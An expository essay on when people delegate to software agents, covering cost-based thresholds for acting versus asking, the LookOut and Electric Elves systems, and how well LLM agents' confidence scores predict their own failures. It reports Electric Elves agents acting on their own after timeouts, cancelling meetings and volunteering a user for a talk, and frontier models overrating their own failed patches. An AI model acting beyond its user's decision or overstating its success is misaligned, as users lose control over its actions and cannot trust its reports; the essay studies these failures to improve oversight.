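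A person may delegate to an agent she thinks is bad at the job because she believes delegating is better than the alternative. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this belief dependence, and holding it does not require even slight trust in the agent.

Other people delegate without forming an expectation. For example, an employer might install calendar agents with the do-it threshold already set at 0.8, and a new employee might never open the settings. The agent answers some of her mail and she relies on it. Marsh leaves blind trust off his scale because he thinks trusting somebody involves having considered them, so by his definition she doesn't trust the agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone count expectations without evidence as part of trust and call them faith, but she may not have even those expectations.

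The employer arguably did the delegating here, but users also delegate for reasons other than trust. One user may have switched the function on herself two years ago and left it on out of habit, though she has not read a report since and couldn't say whether the agent is any good. Another may turn off an agent's approval prompts because she is sick of clicking on them.

Saving effort is itself a reason to delegate. To predict which tasks a person will take on, Centeio Jorge and colleagues draw on research suggesting that when two tasks offer equal rewards, people choose the one that takes less effort. If so, people probably sometimes let a program do a job just because it is tedious.

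These cases show that people sometimes delegate without trust. They don't establish how often this happens, and trust may well be the usual reason for handing over anything important.

### Trusting without delegating

Maes and Kozierok also expect more trust to lead to more delegation, but for some tasks it doesn't. A user may believe that her agent is competent and would serve her well, and still answer old friends herself because she likes writing to them. A department head may handle some invitations herself because she, not the agent, would be held responsible if it turned down the wrong person.

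In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, these users trust the agent's abilities and disposition but don't believe that they are better off relying on it. The user who answers a job interview herself may be unwilling to risk the damage a wrong reply could do, whether she thinks the agent is right 99% or 99.9% of the time. A designer who assumes that she kept the task because she undertrusts the agent may try to build trust that she already has.

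### When people should delegate

It may still be true that people should trust an agent before they delegate to it, even if they don't always do so. Perhaps the employee who never opened the settings should have thought about whether to trust the agent. But trust itself is a poor standard for deciding when to delegate, because people can have or lack it for bad reasons.

In Marsh's account of temperament, optimists estimate their trust in another agent from the highest value they remember, pessimists from the lowest, and realists from the average. Suppose three users remember the same trust values for an agent, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and agree on a utility of 0.8, a competence of 0.7 and a risk of 0.4. By the test above, the pessimist gets 0.14, the realist 0.48 and the optimist 0.96, so the pessimist refuses and the other two delegate. They have had the same experience with the same agent, so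 it can't be right for each of them to act on their own level of trust.

Castelfranchi and Falcone offer a better standard: a decision to trust is rational when the person's beliefs about the agent rest on good evidence and her degree of trust is high enough for the risk she perceives. She doesn't have to understand how the program works, and repeated experience can be enough evidence. Besides overtrust, they describe a user who judges the agent correctly but still takes an unwise risk by relying on it.

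Trusting too little causes problems too. Castelfranchi and Falcone mention missed opportunities, endless checking, and instructions so detailed that the agent can't use what it knows. They also think a person can collect too much evidence. If a user studies her agent's record for six months before she lets it accept a lunch invitation, her opinion of it may be very well founded, but she has had to answer six months of invitations herself. She should have stopped when more evidence was no longer worth the effort of getting it.

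Requiring warranted trust, meaning trust that the evidence supports, before any delegation is a problem because much of the evidence comes from seeing what the agent does when it is left alone. Some evidence can come earlier, from the agent's suggestions or other users' reports, but somebody has to take a risk to get the rest. Marsh cites research which found that taking a risk is a prerequisite for a trusting relationship, and he thinks it may be sensible for one party to take a risk with another even when its trust in the other is too low.

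So a user may be right to let a new agent answer lunch invitations for a week, although she has little idea yet how good it is, because she has good reason to believe that a botched lunch won't matter much. The user with eighty invitations is in a similar position if her estimates are sound. Both users have good grounds to expect that delegating, with whatever safeguards they have, will turn out better than the alternative, and that seems to be what the normative reading should require.

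A person needs good grounds for delegating a task to an agent. If mistakes would do little harm, or she can catch them in time, those grounds can come mostly from the situation. If the agent could delete the only copy of her files, they have to come mostly from the agent itself, so she needs warranted trust in it. She can go ahead despite feeling nervous if she has seen it do this kind of job well many times, but she should keep the job herself if she feels comfortable only because it has a friendly manner.

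## How high the threshold should be

Maes and Kozierok let the user choose the do-it threshold, the confidence above which the agent acts without asking. She can work out a sensible value if she can estimate how much harm a mistake would do her and how much bother it is to answer a question.

Suppose the agent has a probability p of being right about an action. If it acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. A mistake costs L, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. If the agent asks first and the person always answers correctly, there is no mistake, and the only cost is c, the trouble of answering. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than c, so the agent should:

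act if p > 1 − c/L

Say a question takes the user half a minute to answer. Filing a message in the wrong folder might waste one minute of their time, accepting the wrong meeting ten minutes, and sending a client the wrong contract 1,000 minutes, or about two working days.

| Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Expected cost of acting when p = 0.9 | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 | 0.1 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
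| 10 minutes | 0.95 | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.9995 | 100 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

An agent that is right nine times in ten should file the message without asking, but ask about the meeting and the contract. A single threshold for all three would be wrong for at least two of them. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would ask about folders when p was 0.6 or 0.9, and the user would spend half a minute each time to avoid a smaller expected loss. It would also send a contract without asking when p was 0.96, which saves her half a minute but loses her 40 minutes on average. If she has to guess at a threshold, she should usually guess high, because one that is too high never wastes more than the time a question takes, while one that is too low can lose her far more.

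The time a user loses to a question also varies. If she is concentrating and loses five minutes to the interruption, the confidence threshold for risking a ten-minute mistake falls from 0.95 to 0.5.

The formula requires the agent's actual chance of being right, which its confidence score may not match. It also assumes that the user never approves a mistake. If she sometimes does, asking her prevents fewer mistakes, so the threshold should be lower.

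### Chow's rule

Engineers already had this calculation in pattern recognition, where a program sorts things such as handwritten digits into classes and can reject a difficult case, leaving it for a person, instead of guessing. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when to reject. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the program should reject a case when the expected loss from classifying it is higher than the loss from rejecting it. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the program should classify only when its most probable answer has a probability above 1 − c. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still defines optimal rejection by Chow's rule.

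*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program doesn't need to know the exact probability that it is right. If the cost of rejection, c, is 0.2, it only needs to know that the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of rejection varies from case to case, so the threshold does too. A calendar agent could use this approach to ask fewer questions at midnight than at noon.

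Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. If the threshold drops from 0.81 to 0.80, a few more cases are accepted, and about one in five of them will be wrong. Adding up the errors from each such step, from 1 down to the chosen threshold, gives the total number of errors without checking the answers. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probabilities are inaccurate, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

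### LookOut: doing nothing, asking or acting

A calendar agent can also do nothing, which is often what its user wants. Horvitz included this option in the calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He used the calculation in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook e-mail and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something or look at her calendar. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for her to correct and save.

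Horvitz's p is therefore the probability that the user wants the service, whereas Maes and Kozierok's score concerns whether the agent has predicted her action correctly. He assigns a utility, a value between 0 and 1, to each of four outcomes. The numbers here are only for illustration:

- LookOut acts and she wanted help: 1.
- LookOut acts and she didn't want help: 0.2.
- LookOut does nothing and she wanted help: 0.4.
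- LookOut does nothing and she didn't want help: 1.

The expected utility of acting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2, and that of doing nothing is p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1. Horvitz calls the probability at which the two are equal p*. Solving for it gives:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

The harm is what the user loses if LookOut acts when she doesn't want help, which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The benefit is what she gains if it acts when she does, which is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The threshold p* is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit, so it is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. LookOut should act when the probability that she wants help is above p* and do nothing when it is below.

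Asking adds two more utilities. Suppose a question has a utility of 0.9 if she wants help, slightly below 1 because it delays the help, and 0.8 if she doesn't. Comparing doing nothing with asking in the same way gives a threshold of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and comparing asking with acting gives 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. LookOut should do nothing below 0.29, ask between the two and act above 0.86. Maes and Kozierok's tell-me and do-it thresholds divide the range in the same way. If a question lowers utility by c whether or not she wants help, and an unwanted action lowers it by L, the upper threshold is again 1 − c/L.

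The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted window might be worth 0 instead of 0.2, and the upper threshold rises to 0.89. On a large screen, where the window doesn't cover what she is reading, it might be worth 0.5, and the upper threshold falls to 0.75. If she is in a hurry, and it is worth only 0.1 for LookOut to do nothing when she wants help, LookOut should start asking at 0.2 instead of 0.29. If questions annoy her so much that they are worth 0.6 when she wants help and 0.5 when she doesn't, asking is never the best choice, and LookOut should do nothing below a threshold of 0.57 and act above it.

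Questions annoy users less when they come at the right moment. Horvitz timed how long several users spent reading a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offer of help until the user was probably ready.

Users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that setting a threshold directly implies assumptions about the utilities. For example, a user who sets a do-it threshold of 0.8 for acceptances and 0.95 for refusals behaves as if a wrong acceptance were as bad as being asked five questions, and a wrong refusal as bad as being asked twenty. If that seems absurd to her, she should change the thresholds. Horvitz does not report testing whether people were better off with thresholds calculated from utilities.

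### Costs that are hard to count

**Irreversible actions.** Suppose an agent might delete the only copy of a chapter that took its user 100 hours to write. With L at 6,000 minutes and c at half a minute, the threshold is about 0.99992, or one mistake in 12,000 deletions. To be 95% sure that the agent is this reliable, someone would have to watch it make about 36,000 such deletions without a mistake. Hardly anyone will have such a record, so the agent should ask before deleting.

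The user can also make the mistake less harmful. If the agent moves files to a folder that keeps them for a month, and she can recover one in five minutes, the threshold drops to 0.9. Horvitz recommends designing for this, and also having the agent do less when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't find a definite date in a message, it showed the user the relevant week and let her choose.

Some losses seem too bad to measure in minutes, but treating them as infinite would make the agent ask about everything. If the loss L is infinite, the threshold is 1, and the agent must ask however sure it is, because almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to disaster. To let the agent act at all, someone has to decide how small a chance of disaster to ignore, and that requires weighing the disaster against the minutes spent asking.

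A user saves half a minute by accepting the agent's action without checking it, but a mistake may also take up a colleague's time. When a mistake wastes two minutes of her time and thirty of the colleague's, counting only her own loss gives a threshold of 0.75, while counting both gives about 0.98. She may never hear about the colleague's lost half-hour, so experience with the agent won't necessarily lead her to raise the threshold.

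Counting other people can also lower the threshold, because they may have to wait while the agent asks. If a mistake would waste 100 minutes and asking takes only half a minute of the user's time, the threshold is 0.995. If six colleagues must each wait five minutes for the user's answer, asking takes up another thirty minutes and the threshold falls to about 0.7. Adding the minutes together treats everyone's time as equally valuable and ignores whether the colleagues would have agreed to the risk.

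When nobody can estimate precisely how much time a mistake would waste, a rough range is often enough. If a mistake might waste anywhere from 10 to 1,000 minutes, the threshold is somewhere between 0.95 and 0.9995. Wherever the threshold lies in that range, an agent should ask if p is 0.9 and act if p is 0.9999. If p is between the two limits, asking is the safer choice, since it wastes half a minute at most.

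*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets limits on the share of cases that a program may reject and finds the classifier that does best within them, which avoids the need to estimate costs. A calendar user could similarly tell her agent to ask at most five questions a day, and the agent would ask about the five invitations it was least sure of. Choosing that limit is much easier than estimating L. But the five invitations might all be for lunches, while the agent answers a job interview invitation without asking because it is slightly more confident about that one.

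The formula still works for many small actions if their losses simply add up. Suppose an agent sends 100 replies, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, and each wrong reply loses the user ten minutes. The agent will make about five mistakes, which shouldn't surprise the user even though each reply looked safe. The total loss is fifty minutes, the same as answering 100 questions at thirty seconds each.

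The threshold should be higher when the actions depend on each other. Suppose a task has twenty steps, and a mistake at any step would take ten minutes to fix if noticed immediately. That suggests a threshold of 0.95, but at that level the agent has only a 36% chance of completing all twenty steps without a mistake. If nobody notices a mistake until the end, and the whole task then takes 100 minutes to redo, L is closer to 100 and the threshold should be about 0.995, which raises the chance of finishing without a mistake to 90%.

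An agent can also repeat a mistake. If it misunderstands "next Friday", it may answer forty invitations wrongly before its user reads the report, so the harm counted for the first mistake should include the harm from the other thirty-nine. The user could limit this by having the agent check with her after the first few replies of a new kind.

### Electric Elves: when nobody answers

When a LookOut user ignored a question, the program apologised and disappeared, and nothing else happened. In Electric Elves, a University of Southern California project, colleagues could be standing in a meeting room while an agent waited for its user's answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe these agents in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Each member of a research group had one, called a Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It rescheduled meetings when its user was late, offered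 her as a speaker at research meetings, and ordered her lunch.

The first version of Friday followed CAP, an earlier meeting scheduler, in using decision trees, which are branching sets of tests that a program learns from examples. Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each decision, asked the user what she wanted to do, and used her answers to learn a tree that predicted her choice. It also asked whether she wanted it to make such decisions by itself in future, and learned a second tree from those answers. If the second tree indicated that it should act, Friday did what the first one predicted. Neither tree took into account how bad a mistake would be.

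If the second tree indicated that it should ask, Friday waited for the user's answer indefinitely, and so did her colleagues. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user hadn't answered within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. This helped at first, but once the system was running day and night it led to what Scerri and colleagues call "dramatic failures":

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
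- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the time limit ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had again generalised from too few examples, and the time limit had run out.

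In the second and fourth cases, Friday acted because nobody had answered, not because it had become more confident. The time limit made it act on its own in situations where it had learned to ask.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent shouldn't have to make a single choice between asking and acting, so they had their agent, Friday, plan a sequence of steps. For example, it could ask the user, postpone the meeting to give her more time, ask again, and finally decide for itself. To compare sequences, they estimated how good the user's and Friday's decisions were, how soon she was likely to answer, and how much harm was done by keeping people waiting and by postponing the meeting.

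For example, suppose six people are waiting for a user who may not be coming. Friday could cancel the meeting with a 0.8 chance of being right, and a wrong cancellation would cost everyone 600 minutes in total. She has only a handheld device with her, and the researchers found that users took an hour on average to answer on those. Friday has at least four options:

- Cancelling at once has an expected cost of 0.2 × 600, or 120 minutes.
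- Waiting until she answers costs six people an hour each on average, or 360 minutes.
- Waiting five minutes and then cancelling costs about 139 minutes, because there is only an 8% chance that she answers in time.
- Postponing the meeting by an hour, at a cost of 30 minutes for the inconvenience, and cancelling only if she still hasn't answered costs about 74 minutes.

The last two figures are based on the assumption that she is equally likely to answer at any moment. The formula p > 1 − c/L can't yield the last option, because it represents asking as a single step with a fixed cost.

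Scerri and colleagues showed that postponing a decision helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer. If she almost certainly won't, the extra time is wasted, and if she is about to answer anyway, it is unnecessary. They also worked out that Friday should stop waiting and decide when the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of having her decide instead. If the cost of waiting isn't accelerating and her chance of answering stays the same, Friday should leave the decision to her for as long as it takes, even though the total cost may become high.

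They put these estimates into a Markov decision process, a method for choosing the best action in every possible situation, taking into account what may follow. A single meeting had 2,800 possible situations, depending on things like the time and the user's location. Friday could postpone a meeting up to three times.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the four failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions that came a few minutes earlier than necessary. But some users started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

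This is encouraging, but the users belonged to the researchers' own group, and nobody ran the old version alongside the new one. The new version also made two changes at once, taking account of costs and planning ahead. A heavy penalty for wrong cancellations might have been enough to save the meeting with the director, but avoiding the 50 short postponements required planning.

The researchers also varied the stakes and counted the situations in which Friday would ask. As the stakes rose, Friday asked in more situations at first, then in fewer. When keeping colleagues waiting did little harm, Friday's mistakes did little harm too, so it acted alone. It also acted alone when keeping them waiting did great harm, even though its decisions were poor, because it couldn't risk a slow reply.

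A fixed rule was good enough for choosing a speaker for the research meeting, one of Friday's jobs. The meetings were much alike and offers to speak came in fairly steadily, so the stakes hardly changed from week to week. The researchers replaced the planning program with three lines of code that left the choice to the group's leader for a while and then made it automatically. The two versions made their choices within hours of each other when run on records of past meetings.

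Users often knew things about themselves that the estimates left out. Scerri and colleagues let them forbid particular actions, and some told their Friday agents never to move a meeting to lunchtime, which meant they didn't have to state the value of lunch in minutes. But no single user was willing or able to supply ten rules, and even ten rules collected from the whole group left Friday with many decisions to make.

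### Learning what help each user wants

Scerri and colleagues wrote the costs into the program. Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Personalizing user–agent interaction*, object that such utilities, whether they come from the program's defaults, the user or an expert, don't reflect how a particular user wants the agent to treat her in a particular situation. They also criticize confidence thresholds as fixed and the same for every action. That isn't quite fair to Maes and Kozierok, who let users set a threshold for each type of action and change it later.

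A difficult objection to confidence thresholds is that confidence in a solution doesn't show whether the user wants it. Suppose an agent has a 0.98 chance of predicting a reply correctly, but the user prefers to write three in ten of these replies herself. If the agent's accuracy is unrelated to her preference, the chance that the reply is right and that she wants the agent to send it is 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.69. This is below a threshold of 0.95, so the agent should ask, but it will act if it uses only the 0.98.

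Schiaffino and Amandi's program WATSON, which did better than the confidence-based agent on constructed calendar data, looks for patterns in how a user has reacted to earlier help. For example, after WATSON sends a user a quiet notice about a clash with a meeting in her office, she may repeatedly tell it to interrupt her next time. They give each pattern a certainty based mostly on how often it occurs, adjusted for supporting or contradicting evidence. In their example, the pattern covers 60% of the exchanges and nothing contradicts it, so its certainty is 0.57, well above the 0.2 that WATSON requires to rely on a pattern.

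WATSON had the higher average, but some of its results were poor. When one user scheduled new events, WATSON chose the right kind of help 50% of the time and the confidence-based agent 37.5%. Schiaffino and Amandi don't report a statistical test of the overall difference, and the data reflect so few people's preferences that a different group could easily have produced a larger or smaller difference.

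Schiaffino and Amandi also tried a related program on real users, which learned whether to warn a user about a problem, suggest a solution or do nothing. Thirty people used a calendar agent, half with the learning program and half without, and their reactions determined whether each piece of help counted as correct. The agent with the learning program did better and improved over the sessions. Schiaffino and Amandi present this only as a graph of averages, but it is better evidence than the constructed data because people were responding to help they had received.

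*The IONWI Algorithm* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2006) describes another of their programs, which learned only when to interrupt. On 26 sets of calendar data, about 91% of the preferences it inferred were correct, including some that the users hadn't mentioned. But it missed a quarter of the preferences they had stated. It missed fewer when it had more than 50 exchanges to learn from, so a new user would probably get unwanted interruptions for a while.

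*User–interface agent interaction* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2004) reports a survey of 42 people, few of whom wanted an agent to act freely, however well it had learned their habits. Of those surveyed, 45% would let an agent act for them if they knew exactly what it was going to do, 36% only if they had asked it to, and 15% only in situations that couldn't compromise them. They were thinking of the office assistants and experimental agents of the time, and those with the least experience were the most cautious. Still, a user who wants to know exactly what an agent will do may refuse to let it act at 0.99 confidence as firmly as at 0.8, because a confidence score doesn't show what the agent is about to do.

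## Whether an agent's confidence can be relied on

The cost rule for setting a threshold uses the agent's actual chance of being right. That chance is unknown for any single action, so the agent has to use its confidence score instead. The rule works only if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of actions scored 0.8 are right. The score also needs discrimination, meaning that right actions tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

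### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a calendar agent predicts 100 replies and gets 80 of them right. If it gives every prediction a score of 0.8, its average success rate, the scores are perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which replies to send without approval. With a threshold of 0.75, the agent sends all 100 replies, including the 20 wrong ones, and with a threshold of 0.85 it sends none.

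Suppose an agent makes 100 predictions and gives a confidence of 0.6 to each of the 80 that are right and 0.5 to each of the 20 that are wrong. These scores are badly calibrated, since predictions scored 0.6 are always right and predictions scored 0.5 are always wrong. But if the agent acts without approval only when its confidence is above 0.55, it will act on all the right predictions and none of the wrong ones.

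Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions with similar scores, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of predictions that are right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error is 0 for the constant score and 0.42 for the other set. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the other set has an AUROC of 1.

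The Brier score combines calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The constant score gets 0.16 and the other set gets 0.178, so the constant score comes out slightly ahead even though it is useless as a gate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, therefore recommends reporting calibration and ranking as well as a combined score.

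A builder can correct poor calibration by recording scores and outcomes, then replacing each score with the share of predictions at that score that were right. In the second example, 0.6 becomes 1 and 0.5 becomes 0. This does not help with the constant score, because all 100 predictions still have the same score.

### How to get a score from a language model

Maes and Kozierok's agent computed its confidence score from the past cases it had stored. Most agents in 2026 run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, and it has no such list of cases. Builders have several other ways to get a score.

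A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it computes a probability for each one. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score with almost no extra computation. However, the score measures how likely the wording is rather than the answer. Lin and colleagues point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them.

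The builder can also ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. This works with any model, even one whose owner doesn't reveal token probabilities. Alternatively, a second model, or a second copy of the same one, can act as a judge. It reads the question and the proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right, though it may have blind spots of its own.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. This takes several times as much computation, and the model may make the same mistake every time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which a language model sometimes failed to pick the right option in any of 20 tries. Agreement is also hard to define for actions, since two agents can edit different files and both fix the bug.

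Finally, a builder can train a classifier on the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing text. The classifier learns from graded answers which patterns tend to accompany mistakes. The builder must be able to read those internal states, which companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally don't allow.

### Alves and Vermeersch's comparison

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared all of these methods except repeated sampling, which they left out because of the computation it requires. They had Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where an accompanying passage contains the answer. The others came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The model got 81% right.

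Alves and Vermeersch then measured coverage, the share of answers that each score could let through without review while keeping a required percentage of them correct. They trained their main classifier on about 75,000 graded answers, using 2,304 numbers from the model's last layer as input. They also trained classifiers that used only the passage, question and answer, which would work with closed models. Besides using Gemma itself as a judge, they tried Laya, a model that returns a probability instead of text.

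| Source of the score | Calibration error | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 95% on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal states | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
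| Gemma as judge | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma's stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model's stated confidence had one of the lowest calibration errors, but no threshold on it would have allowed any answers to be automated at 90% accuracy. The stated confidence took only eight different values, clustered near the average success rate, so it behaved much like the constant score. Even the answers with the highest stated confidence must have been right less than 90% of the time, or a threshold at that value would have met the target.

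The classifier on internal states had three times the calibration error because its scores were too low. Its Brier score of 0.16 matched that of a constant score. Alves and Vermeersch corrected the calibration with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from scores to outcomes. This reduced the calibration error to 0.006 and the Brier score to 0.09 without changing the ranking of the answers.

AUROC isn't enough to evaluate a gate either. The three text-only classifiers and the token probabilities all had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a strict gate uses only the top of it, where even a few confident mistakes can force the threshold up.

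At the 95% target, the classifier on internal states let through mistakes amounting to about 3% of all answers. Of the answers it left for people to review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would spend more of their time on mistakes.

The classifier did worse on six question-answering datasets it hadn't been trained on. When Alves and Vermeersch kept its threshold at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Choosing the threshold again brought accuracy back to 95%, but coverage was 20.7% instead of 62.1%. The 20.7% is a best case, because they chose the threshold on the same answers they used to measure coverage. The model was right only 65% of the time on these datasets, and the classifier was also worse at ranking the model's answers. The data don't show how much each contributed to the worse results.

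The experiment gives good reason to test how well a score works as a gate before using it as one, but it doesn't settle which method is best for agents. It used one small model, which answered questions and took no actions. A larger model might be better at judging answers or stating its confidence. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the judge's AUROC was 0.66 and the classifier's was 0.62, but there were too few questions to tell which was better. Both authors work at Egen AI, a commercial firm, so an independent replication would be useful.

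### Frontier models judging their own work

Larger models don't necessarily detect their own failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models (the most capable at the time) on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model did the work and another copy estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished patch. The second copy could search the code but couldn't run it.

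| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Average estimate after reading the patch | AUROC before starting | AUROC after reading the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Across all the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, so a threshold of 0.7 for acting without approval would have let most of the failures through. Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after it, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the estimate even when it doesn't work.

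Confidence estimates made during a run were no better at predicting failure. Claude's average estimate fell from 0.58 when a run was one quarter complete to 0.17 when it was three quarters complete, but the drop was similar in successful and failed runs. A user who told the agent to stop when its confidence dropped would also have stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

Asking the second copy to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one task, the agent had to make a library website's search return an extra identifier, and its patch failed. One reviewer, asked whether the patch was correct, gave it an 85% chance of being correct. Another, told to find problems, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out and gave it a 25% chance.

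Across all tasks, this instruction reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per review. It lowered GPT's estimates equally for good and bad patches, so simple recalibration would have worked better. It lowered Claude's and Gemini's estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, but the difference was again small enough to be due to chance.

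Consulting several models may not help if they are all overconfident. Before starting work, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

*Blind Spots* (2026) reports that models were overconfident by different amounts on tasks in a command-line terminal. Before taking any action, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

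A more capable model isn't always better calibrated. Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, the same 300 questions, which required combining facts from different articles. Gemini got 72% right and Qwen 66%, but Gemini's calibration error was 0.248, about twice Qwen's 0.125.

### Confidence over many steps

If an agent has a 0.99 chance of getting each step right and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all twenty steps of a task right is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. For fifty steps, it is about 0.61. To have a 0.95 chance of getting all twenty right, the agent needs a chance of about 0.9974 at each step.

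Small errors in calibration also accumulate over many steps. Suppose an agent gives each step a score of 0.99 but is right only 95% of the time. Over twenty steps, multiplying the scores gives 0.82, but the real chance that all twenty are right is 0.36. Lin and colleagues found the same effect when they joined questions into chains of four. Calibration errors were 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on the chains.

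Multiplying the steps' confidence scores also gives the wrong overall probability when the steps depend on each other, even if every score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. Each has a 0.5 chance, so multiplying gives 0.25, but the chance that both succeed is 0.5. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the chance that both succeed is zero.

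They measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find, move and use objects. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first twenty steps gave 49%, but the agent got all twenty right 62% of the time, because runs that had gone well so far tended to keep going well. An agent's real chance of finishing can therefore be higher than the product of its step scores. It can also be much lower if those scores are too optimistic.

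An agent can sometimes recover from a wrong step by noticing it and trying again. In the ALFWorld runs where Qwen made a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through, and the agent's stated confidence in that action averaged 0.86. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of these runs ended in success.

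A forecast for the whole task avoids the multiplication, but it can still be inaccurate. Qwen's forecasts were on average 12 points too low during the first ten steps and 42 points too high during the last ten before the 50-step limit. Successful runs usually finished early, so an agent still working at step 45 was probably failing. A simple program that used only the number of steps taken had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's forecasts. With a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, worse than the 0.5 expected from chance, because failing runs tended to get higher forecasts than successful ones.

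Training can make an agent's forecasts more useful. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model when its confidence at each step matched the outcome of the task. On recorded runs in three simulated settings, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. However, a predictor based only on step number and output length matched or beat the trained model in two of the three settings.

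Hathidara also trained an agent as it worked in ALFWorld, and the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It mainly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A confidence score like this could help a user decide whether to hand over a task, but would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt one.

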